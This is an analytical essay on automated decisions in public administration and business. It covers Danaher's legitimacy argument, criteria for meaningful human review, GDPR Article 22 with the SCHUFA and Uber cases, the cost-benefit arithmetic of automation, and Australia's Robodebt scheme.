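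So the result depends on *H*. The lower figure might cover a few missed payments and the staff time to correct them. The higher one might include an eviction, or an illness that gets worse because the claimant can't afford her medicine. Someone has to decide which of these harms count and how much. Whoever sets *H* in the software makes policy for every case, whereas a street-level officer who makes a similar rough judgement affects only the people whose files she handles.

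An agency can set a threshold without writing down a value for *H*. A manager may choose 0.70 because it produces about as many refusals as the appeals team can handle. But the choice still implies a value, because a threshold *t* is the cheapest one only if *H* equals *F* × *t*/(1 − *t*). With fraud at £4,000, a threshold of 0.70 implies that refusing an honest claimant costs about £9,300. Anyone who knows the threshold and the cost of fraud can calculate this figure and ask the agency whether it intended it, which is a good reason to publish the threshold. Zouridis and colleagues say that discretion in these offices now lies in turning legal standards into "parametrized variables", and *H* is a clear example.

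The rule also covers only two options, paying and refusing. Suppose the agency could instead ring the claimant for £50, and the call always settled whether she was honest. With *H* at £1,000, ringing would be cheaper than paying whenever *p* is above 0.0125 and cheaper than refusing whenever *p* is below 0.95, so it would be the best choice for nearly every doubtful claim. Real calls are less conclusive, but the example suggests that leaving the call out of the software can matter more than where the designer puts the threshold.

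### Danaher's argument about legitimacy

Danaher thinks that something may be wrong even if the designers choose well and the decisions are good. He asks whether people can understand decisions based on the data, and sets aside the familiar worry about how organisations collect it.

Danaher's question is about *legitimacy*, which public decisions must have for a government to have the right to force them on people. Some philosophers think a procedure is legitimate if it produces good results. Others think its legitimacy depends on how it treats people, for example whether they can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher thinks both matter. If only results counted, mistreating a witness could be justified whenever it produced more accurate evidence.

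Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if there are better and worse political outcomes, and some people are better at recognising them, it doesn't follow that those people should be in charge. A government owes people reasons they can understand, and experts may be unable to provide them. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. We adopt them because they are faster or more accurate, and gradually end up with decisions that nobody can follow. His argument runs as follows.

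1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must be open to human participation and understanding.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both.
3. So reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how much understanding it demands. Danaher argues that a state that treats its citizens as equals must let them examine and challenge the factors that its software uses, though they don't need to follow every line of code. He rejects the suggestion that they need to know only the general idea, such as that a tax authority's software looks for likely evaders. By Danaher's standard, a claimant who learns that she scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80 also needs to know what raised her score.

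Danaher gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and governments keep many systems secret to stop people from gaming them or to protect trade secrets. Machine learning produces rules that its programmers often can't explain. And programmers build each new algorithm on top of others, so the result depends on how they all interact.

The Dutch systems support this premise better than Danaher's warehouse example, which involves no public decisions. The child benefit and tax programs used no machine learning, only calculations with data. Yet Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts could hardly trace the programs' decision rules, because staff had added to old software for years and modernized only its appearance.

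Danaher calls algocracy a threat to legitimacy, but he does not claim that every decision by software is illegitimate, and he opposes simply dismantling such systems. An understaffed tax authority can use algorithms to find evasion that its inspectors would miss, and the money pays for public services. He thinks software might also treat minorities more fairly than officials do, if its designers take care not to copy the officials' biases. A government therefore has to weigh these gains against what people lose in understanding and participation, and Danaher gives no exact method for doing so.

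### Replies to the argument

One reply is that bureaucracy was opaque long before computers. The student whose grant depended on a car he had parked outside the window probably never knew that it did. If decisions must be understandable to be legitimate, the old grants office did badly too. Danaher accepts that people already depend on experts to explain the decisions that affect them, but sees this as a compromise that we should improve on if we can. He also worries that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

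Software can make a rule easier to see, because a programmer has to write down what an official could leave unsaid. Katzenbach and Ulbricht cite systems in Austria and Poland that scored unemployed people and set off public arguments about previously hidden assumptions. This happens only where the operator discloses the rule, so it is a better reason to publish rules than to automate decisions.

Another reply is that elected bodies can authorise these systems. Few people understand the whole tax code, but they can accept it as legitimate because a parliament passed it and they can vote that parliament out. The Dutch parliament passed the law behind the automated grants. However, Bovens and Zouridis report that politicians approved the rule changes and the spending on computers without explicitly debating whether they wanted the transformation that followed. Parliament had also approved a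 statute, but the students were governed by the designers' translation of it, which was wrong on travel expenses.

Bovens and Zouridis suggest several remedies. Parliament could review how new rules will work in software before an agency applies them, and agencies could publish their decision trees online. Hardship clauses could let people raise circumstances that the program doesn't cover, and an agency could promise that a member of staff will look at any case on request. These measures would make the appeal to elected bodies much stronger. If parliament debated the value of *H*, it would authorise the threshold in a way that merely paying for the computers does not, though the debate would still not explain to a claimant why her own score was high.

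A simpler model might let people understand decisions about them. If an agency adds up points for five listed facts, the claimant can check each fact and see which one counted against her. Danaher agrees that designers could in principle build systems that people can understand, but he expects secrecy and commercial interests to get in the way, and some loss of performance. How much performance an agency would lose depends on the task, so the possible loss is a weak reason for not trying. The Dutch programs present a harder problem, because each of their calculations was simple but the whole was still untraceable. An agency that wants people to understand its decisions therefore has to keep the entire system simple, including the data it gets from other agencies.

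Danaher also considers giving everyone their own algorithm to explain the others. This is much easier to imagine than when he wrote, because a claimant can now show an official letter to a chatbot and ask what it means. He doubts such algorithms would help enough. In chess, teams of a human and a computer could beat either alone at the time, but very strong human players were sometimes a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often, and the best partners deferred to it. Someone who defers to her own software in order to challenge the agency's may win her case without understanding either system. She would probably still be glad to win, and a chatbot that helps her write an objection has at least helped her take part.

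### Governments and AI agents

The Dutch programs applied rules that people had written. Some governments now want to go further and use *AI agents*, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These governments often announce systems that may not actually be in use.

In January 2025 the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, announced a digital strategy with a budget of 13 billion dirhams. The government aims to automate all its processes and become "AI-native" by 2027. This target leaves open who would decide what. Abu Dhabi could meet it with an officer still approving every refusal, or with programs as simple as one that compares two dates.

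The American example is more modest but more concrete. In June 2025 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people, announced a trial called WISeR. It began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help check requests for certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators, before Medicare pays for them. Under the agency's rules, only a licensed clinician may decide to refuse a request. WISeR is therefore a screen-level system with a human in the loop, not an agent that handles a case from start to finish. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them an incentive to treat *F* as large and *H* as small, unless the agency's checks on wrongful refusals offset it.

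If an agency did hand whole cases to an agent, it would be harder to say who had set *H*. A designer might instruct the agent to refuse claims that look suspicious, and how suspicious a claim had to be would then depend on the model's training. Nobody at the agency would have chosen a threshold, though the agent would still refuse some claims and pay others. To find out what policy the agent was following, the agency would have to give it test claims with known levels of risk and see where the refusals began.

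## When a decision counts as made without a human

The program that closes the late claim at midnight seems a clear case of a decision made without a human, even though many people contributed to it. Someone chose 15 March as the deadline, a programmer wrote the comparison of dates, a manager approved it, and a clerk may have typed in the claimant's details. In some agencies the letter also carries an official's signature. If any human contribution meant that a human had made the decision, no decision would count as automated, and a law about automated decisions would never apply.

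*What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* describes algorithmic systems as a fabric in which "everywhere there are people making little stitches". People change these systems when a scandal breaks or a manager gets a bad recommendation. This is a good answer to a company that blames its algorithm as if nobody controlled it, but it is less useful to a claimant who wants to know whether anybody could have taken her hospital stay into account before her payments stopped.

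### Five criteria

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) leaves designers out of the loop because it focuses on what happens to the particular person affected. It defines a human as in the loop only if she has some meaningful influence over individual cases after a machine has sorted them. Her influence can range from moving a case up the queue to granting or refusing a benefit. The manager who set a threshold of 0.70 was not in the loop by this definition, because although he affected thousands of claims, he never looked at one and could not have made an exception for anybody.

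"Meaningful influence" needs spelling out before anyone can check for it. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Does the person see the case itself, or only a name and a score?
2. Does she understand the grounds for the output well enough to notice when they don't fit?
3. Does she have the authority to depart from it?
4. Does she have the time?
5. Does she sometimes depart from it?

The officer needs the first four to change a result, and if she lacks any of them, her approval is usually a formality. If she has full authority but only eight seconds per file, she can't use that authority. The fifth is evidence of whether she has the other four, since she may have less freedom than her job description suggests.

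A longer unbroken run of approvals is stronger evidence that an officer isn't checking the system's decisions properly. Suppose that a system is wrong about 5% of the claims it flags, and that an attentive officer would catch half of those mistakes. She should then overrule it in 2.5% of cases, so the chance that she approves *n* flags in a row is 0.975 to the power of *n*. For 40 flags this is about 0.36, so an unbroken run is weak evidence. For 400 flags it is about 1 in 25,000, so an officer who has approved that many in a row is almost certainly not checking them properly, unless the system is much better than her managers assumed. Overruling the system doesn't prove that she uses her judgement either, because if her managers told her to overrule one file in forty, she could choose the files at random.

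### Appearing to decide and deciding

A person can appear to make a decision without making it, or make it without appearing to. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues set out these possibilities in a grid.

| | A person decides | No person decides |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to decide** | Manifest humanity: a judge hears a case | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk can only repeat the rule |
| **No person appears to decide** | Faux automation: hidden staff do the machine's work | Full automation: a machine openly acts alone |

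(A skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep as ornament after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera.)

Their example of a human who decides nothing is a clerk at an American vehicle-licensing office. A driver comes to register her car with her insurance card on her phone, and the clerk tells her that it must be on paper, with no exceptions. Because she is talking to a person, she may think that a good enough argument will help, but the clerk has no authority to accept the card. Connecticut later began accepting digital cards. They remark that this made the system more forgiving but no more human. A later deadline would likewise have saved the claimant's benefit, but still nobody would have considered her case.

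There can be good reasons to keep a person involved even when they don't affect the result. One patient's family was upset that a doctor used a video screen on a robot to tell him he was dying. A person in the room can break bad news kindly without having any say over the prognosis. The danger is that people will overestimate their chance of getting an exception. A claimant might spend a week pleading with helpline staff who can't change anything, and miss the deadline for a formal appeal.

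Hidden human work is common because full automation is hard to build. Theranos advertised machines that could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood. The machines didn't work, so technicians did the tests out of sight on standard equipment bought from competitors. In a less fraudulent case, Amazon's staff reviewed recordings from its Alexa speakers to improve the software, while customers thought the devices were fully automated.

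This matters more when the hidden person is deciding about someone. Suppose a website seems to reject an applicant for a flat by formula, but an employee who disliked her photograph made the decision. She may never suspect prejudice, and a complaint about automation would be misdirected. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that both mismatches make it harder for the public to decide which decisions it wants to automate. Voters are unlikely to debate whether software should refuse benefits if officials appear to be making those decisions.

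### What Article 22 requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The regulation doesn't define "decision". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the word broadly, so it can cover a calculation that one organisation makes and another acts on.

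Most disputes are about the word "solely". Without it, the article would also cover a decision by an officer who reads a score and then thinks for an hour. Taken too literally, it would let any organisation escape the rule by having someone sign the output. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Someone who routinely applies the output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. According to the National Law Review, the reviewer also needs enough information, and routine approval of a recommendation is unlikely to be enough. Together, these requirements are close to the five criteria, although the guidelines do not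 bind courts.

"Profiling" means using automated processing to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether they will pay their debts. The article also covers automated decisions that don't involve profiling, so a program that compares two dates can fall under it.

Ending a benefit has a legal effect because it changes the claimant's legal position. Effects of similar significance include losing income, being refused credit or insurance, and being rejected for a job. A film recommendation would not normally have either kind of effect.

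The article allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data such as information about the claimant's hospital stay.

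In the EU, the midnight closure would be a solely automated decision with a legal effect. The agency would need a statute authorising it, because the claimant has no contract with the agency and isn't really free to refuse consent when she needs the money. Even with the statute's safeguards, a person might step in only after the program had stopped her payments, and only if she asked.

### The proposed amendment

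By late November 2026, the EU had not changed Article 22 but was considering an amendment. The European Commission had proposed it a year earlier in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision on when organisations may make them. The change may be smaller than it seems, because the Court of Justice already treats the right as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

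The proposal's other change would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies can reasonably argue that a human could nearly always make the decision, given enough staff, so the contract exception would hardly ever apply if "necessary" were read strictly. But if it doesn't matter whether a human could decide, it is unclear what a company would have to show beyond the fact that it automates its contracts. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, warns that the change could make automated decisions easier to justify.

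EDRi reports that the first compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped the rewrite of Article 22, but the Council may have restored it since. The same draft dropped a new definition of scientific research, yet Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) lists such a definition among the proposals in the position that the Council agreed on 21 October. Neither that summary nor White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions automated decisions. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report by two committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations between the two institutions can't begin until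 the Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not yet done on 24 November.

Article 22 could also become harder to enforce without any change to its wording, because a person usually needs the organisation's own records to prove that no human was involved in a decision. Six Uber drivers used their right of access under the GDPR to seek such records, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the company to disclose information about some of its automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute, which applied the proposed amendments to four past cases. They concluded that companies would have broader grounds for refusing such requests, for example by arguing that a worker only wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

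### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case, C-634/21, in which neither of the two organisations involved accepted that it had made an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for the probability that a person will repay her debts and sends it to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated the score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

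If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have owed the woman nothing under Article 22, because it would not have counted as making a decision. The lender could have pointed to an employee who took the final step, and it could not have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court closed the gap by holding that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court's test, much like the fifth criterion, therefore depends on how lenders behave and gives little weight to who formally makes the decision.

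The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. A score that counts as a decision can still be allowed under one of the exceptions, and the Court sent the case back to the German court to examine whether German law provided one.

It also leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A high refusal rate among people with poor scores isn't enough to tell, because they may also have low incomes and large debts, and a careful employee might have refused them anyway. A better test is to compare applicants who are similar apart from the score. If a bank refuses 95% of those with poor scores and 10% of those with good ones, the score largely determines the outcome. If it refuses 95% and 90%, the score has little effect. Oddly, SCHUFA could send the same score to two banks and have made a decision in only one case, depending on what each bank does with it.

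### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a complaint with the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch data protection authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, according to CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far.

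The case covers events from 2018 to 2022. Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud. In some cases its software had flagged them as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or as accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The regulator found that Uber also suspended drivers automatically for low customer ratings and sometimes removed them permanently. CNIL says that these were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention", and that they significantly affected drivers, who can't earn money on the platform while their accounts are blocked. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, in The Next Web, reports that the regulator also found that Uber had violated the drivers' right to be informed.

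A decision can draw on many people's opinions even if no person makes it. Passengers used their own judgement when they chose how many stars to give, but a passenger who gives two stars after a bumpy ride doesn't know the driver's average and isn't deciding whether he should keep his job.

Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision, and that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and were not made permanent without a human review. It denied ever having automated permanent deactivation, contradicting the authority. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

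The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out drivers Uber suspended temporarily. Even a short suspension can cost a driver the week's rent. The driver can dispute it only after losing the income, and being able to dispute it doesn't mean that a person took part in the original decision.

Uber's reply is stronger on permanent deactivation, if its staff really did review those cases. Whether they did depends on what they could see and do. In an earlier Dutch case, four drivers challenged deactivations for suspected fraud, and Uber said that its staff had been involved. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that their involvement was hardly more than symbolic. The ruling doesn't settle the facts of the new case, but it shows that a court may test a company's claim that a human took part.

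Uber has appealed, according to *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, published by the law firm Mills & Reeve in November 2026. For now, the findings are a regulator's, not a court's. Sterling notes that large fines against technology companies often shrink or disappear after years of appeals.

### Three decisions

In the Dutch system of speeding fines, police staff handled every case, but they only entered data and could not change the amount, so by the five criteria no human made the decision. This may be acceptable. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think full automation may be the best option when enforcement is low-stakes, uncontroversial and rote, and a small speeding fine comes close to that. They also accept it for some very grave decisions where nobody should judge who deserves to live, such as drawing lots for who must leave an overloaded boat. Article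 22 of the GDPR allows a statute to authorise automatic fines if it gives drivers suitable safeguards. Where a country treats speeding as a crime, a separate EU directive on police data applies instead, with a similar rule.

A ranked list of job applicants is harder to classify, because a human may decide about some applicants and not others. Suppose that 400 people apply, software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications and invites five people to an interview. She decides about those 20 if she is willing to choose number 17 over number 2. She is allowed to read further down the list but doesn't, so in practice the software rejected the other 380. The company can truthfully say that a human chose everyone it interviewed, even though no human considered most of the applicants.

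The recruiter could also read 20 applications at random from the rest, which may show that the software is ranking good people too low. But each of those 380 applications would have only a 1 in 19 chance of being read by a person, so the software would still decide most of them. The National Law Review points out that recruitment software may also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, even if a human formally makes the final decision. The Act's requirements for high-risk recruitment software don't apply until December 2027.

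Finally, suppose that software flags a benefit claim as fraudulent and an officer approves the refusal in six seconds. She has the authority to reject the flag, but has probably seen only a score and a button. If so, her approval is a *nominal review* and the decision is solely automated in substance. But six seconds may be enough if the screen shows the same payslip under four different names. The agency can find out by checking what she had open and how often she rejects flags, or by adding flags it knows to be false to her queue. If she approves 48 out of 50 of these, she is exercising little judgment.

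It also matters when the money stops. If the software freezes the payments as soon as it raises the flag, and the officer studies the file for an hour the next morning, she makes the final decision, but the software alone has already frozen the payments. The claimant is then in the same position as the suspended Uber drivers.

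## The efficiency argument and who bears the costs

A claimant who waits six weeks for a decision has to borrow money or go without, and taxpayers pay for the officers who make the decision. If a program could reach the same decisions overnight, she would get her money sooner and the agency could spend what it saved on benefits. The strongest form of the argument for replacing officers with a program has four premises.

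1. A machine decides each case sooner and for less money.
2. It decides at least as well as a person would.
3. The saving is not outweighed by costs that the agency moves to the people it decides about.
4. Nothing else of value goes with the human.

So removing the human is an improvement.

Someone who accepts all four premises can hardly reject the conclusion, so a critic has to say which premise is false. A supporter has to defend more than the first premise, because an agency could also decide claims quickly and cheaply by tossing a coin. Accuracy (premise 2) and whatever else officers contribute (premise 4) need separate evidence. Premises 1 and 3 are both about time and money, and it makes sense to test them together because an agency can cut its own costs by shifting work to claimants.

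### When automation saves money

Premise 1 is clearly true of many routine decisions. Computers decide about 9.9 million Dutch tax returns every year. If an official spent ten minutes on each, the returns would take 1.65 million hours, or roughly a year's work for a thousand people. Most taxpayers would wait longer for an answer and gain nothing from the delay.

Automation can also save the public some work. Most British pensioners receive the Winter Fuel Payment, a yearly sum towards heating bills, without applying, because the government already knows their ages and where to send the money. If a million people each avoid half an hour of form-filling, they save 500,000 hours. The payment also reaches people who would never have applied. Anyone the records miss still has to make a claim, but a mistake in this system usually leaves people asking for money they should have received rather than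 proving that they don't owe any.

It is easy to overestimate how much a program will save, even when it works, because the easy claims it handles were already less expensive than average. Suppose that officers process a million claims at an average of €20 each, with the easiest 90% costing €12 each and the rest €92. A program that handles the easy claims for €0.50 each saves the agency €11.50 per claim, or €10.35 million. An estimate based on the €20 average would put the savings at €17.55 million. The agency also has to pay for building the program and changing it whenever the law changes. These costs matter little to a tax office with millions of similar returns, but a small agency might never recover them.

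### What a wrong refusal costs

For premise 3, suppose a million people make honest claims, and the agency can give all the claims either to officers or to a machine.

| | Officers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per claim | €20 | €0.50 |
| Total cost to the agency | €20 million | €0.5 million |
| Wrong refusals | 30,000 (3%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| Wrong refusals put right | 20,000 | 0 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 10,000 | 20,000 |

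The machine makes fewer mistakes than the officers on first decisions and saves the agency €19.5 million. But the officers correct two thirds of their mistakes, for example when a claimant rings to explain, and the machine corrects none, so it leaves 10,000 more people without money they are entitled to. The saving comes to €1,950 for each of these people, so it disappears if a wrong refusal costs them more than that on average, as a few months' lost benefit easily could.

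This comparison slightly favours the officers, because it leaves out what people suffered while waiting for officers to correct their refusals. If the wait cost each of them €200, that adds €4 million to the cost of using officers, and the break-even point rises to €2,350.

The claimants' time, which doesn't appear in the agency's accounts, can matter just as much. The machine saves €19.50 per claim, but if its online form takes each claimant an hour longer than talking to an officer did, and that hour is worth €15, only €4.5 million of the saving is left. Wrong refusals would then need to cost only €450 each to cancel what remains.

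Part of what the victim loses is a gain to the taxpayer. If the agency wrongly withholds €1,500, the treasury still has it, and society as a whole loses only the rest, such as the late fees on her rent and the days she spends on the phone. But the legislature decided that she should have the €1,500, so it would be odd to give the agency credit for keeping it. The agency's accounts may still do so, because 10,000 extra wrong refusals at €1,500 each reduce spending on benefits by €15 million, which looks like a second saving unless an auditor checks who was entitled to the money.

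It also matters who pays. At the break-even point, a country with 10 million taxpayers saves €1.95 for each of them, and 10,000 people lose €1,950 each. Most of us would not think this fair, even though the total gains and losses are equal, particularly as people who claim benefits have little to spare.

Most of the harm in this example comes from the missing corrections. If the agency kept the machine and spent €5 million on staff who found and corrected half of its wrong refusals, 10,000 would stand, as before, and the agency would still save €14.5 million. (Reviewers might not find that many.) But the agency has little financial reason to do this, because the €5 million would come out of its budget and the harm doesn't.

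### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It ran from early 2015 until late 2019 under several official names, which are listed by Services Australia, the agency responsible. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes later investigated it. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes what the scheme changed.

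The Department of Human Services, as the agency was then called, had compared its records with those of the tax office for years. Officers investigated the discrepancies that seemed most likely to involve an overpayment, about 20,000 a year. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the recipient's employer to report what it had paid and when. The department decided whether the recipient owed anything only after these checks.

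Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without any of these checks:

1. Software compared the yearly earnings that an employer had reported to the tax office with the earnings the person had declared to the department.
2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to her and told her to go online to explain.
3. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year, even if she had worked for only part of it.
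4. Wherever the average was higher than the income she could have without losing benefit, the software assumed that the department had overpaid her.
5. The department recovered the money from her current benefit if she had one, or asked for repayments. If she ignored it, debt collectors might call, and the government could take her tax refund.

The error came in at the third step. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares that she earned nothing in them. Spread over all 26 fortnights, her A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefit, or A$13,000 in total.

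Under a simplified rule, a claimant would lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight. The software would calculate that the department had overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The scheme also charged a 10% penalty, which would bring her debt to A$6,435. Nobody warned people what would happen if they agreed with the department's figures, so she could have checked every figure in its letter, confirmed that A$26,000 was correct, and received this bill as a result.

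Averaging gives the right answer when somebody earns the same amount every fortnight of the period, but few people on benefits do. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he adds that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so that they would get help in the fortnights when they had little.

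### The work that recipients had to do

The government expected a package of measures including Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income data. The department had a list of 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Its planners apparently reasoned that if officers had found large debts in 20,000 cases a year, there must be much more money in the unexamined cases. But officers had chosen the most promising cases first, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably already found most of the money. It also pointed out that a mismatch doesn't always mean an overpayment.

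The forecast also depended on keeping staff out of the process. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and the department told its officers to send people back to the website. Many recipients had no easy way of using the website. It sometimes went down, and nobody had tested its screens on the people who would have to use them.

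A recipient who did get through had to find evidence of what she had earned up to five years earlier. The department had told people on its website to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the power to demand these documents itself. Its officers had used that power under the old system, but now recipients had to find the payslips, with no power to make an employer answer.

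In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Some had stopped claiming years before and had moved house, or no longer checked the online account where the department sent its notices. People who didn't know about a notice couldn't object to it, and the software then raised a debt from the average. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

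The hospital patient whose claim closed at midnight was in a similar position, since in both cases the agency treated silence as an answer. She at least knew she had a claim open, whereas some of the Australians first heard of their debts from a debt collector.

### How it lasted four years

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 left out both the averaging and the warning, and falsely stated that the department would assess income as before. By early 2017, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated and reported in April that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report against their critics.

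Appeals to a tribunal did not stop the scheme either. Several tribunal members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so one person's success was little help to the next. In September 2019, after two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court, the government's senior legal adviser told it that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on them in November.

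The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four and found too little admissible evidence to prosecute anyone.

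### What it cost

In September 2019 the agency reported that it had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million, a surplus of A$179 million. The Royal Commission instead found that the government had lost A$565.2 million. The scheme cost A$971.4 million to set up, run and wind back, and saved an estimated A$406.2 million, according to the commission's figures quoted in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a transcript published by the Department of Social Services.

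Robodebt therefore fails premise 1 on the government's own accounts, even without counting its effects on recipients. One reason is that the online system worked so badly that the department had to take on many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The commission did not try to estimate the wider costs to the economy and society, though it regarded them as real.

Some of the harm would be hard to express in money. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts, and it knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter. Families already struggling to pay their bills received debt notices at Christmas.

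In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel the debts it had raised by averaging. It also settled a class action by paying A$112 million in compensation to about 400,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. That is an average of A$280 each. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* calculates that more than half of the recipients got less than A$300, and one in four less than A$50.

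The victims' lawyers went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, the largest from a class action in Australian history (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 registered claimants are to receive an average of A$3,800 each, for a total of A$475 million, which alone is more than the scheme's estimated savings.

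Robodebt victims are due to receive their compensation before the end of 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to stop the money from counting as income. Without the law, the money might have reduced their benefits. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the class action has appealed over the payout.

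News reports often put the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This figure includes repayments of money that the government should never have taken, so the A$565.2 million plus the later compensation is a better measure of what it wasted. The refunds are better evidence of what the scheme cost recipients, many of whom had to manage without that money for years.

### Was automation to blame?

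A defender of automation can reply that Robodebt's problem was an unlawful rule, which a computer happened to apply. Income averaging would have been just as wrong if a clerk had done it by hand, and a computer could have applied a lawful rule just as quickly.

There is good evidence for part of this. In 2015, before the online system existed, department staff ran a version of the scheme manually. They too used tax data to raise a debt if a recipient didn't reply, so having people in the process did not protect recipients from the rule. People also designed the scheme and hid its legal problems. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) didn't recommend banning automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for them, with a clear way to seek a review, plain-language explanations, and published rules that independent experts could examine.

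But the reply wrongly assumes that the department chose the rule and the automation separately. Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the average matched her real income. Otherwise they asked her or her employer. The tax office's data didn't show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and software couldn't ring an employer to find out. Without officers' enquiries, the department needed another source for that figure, so it used the average.

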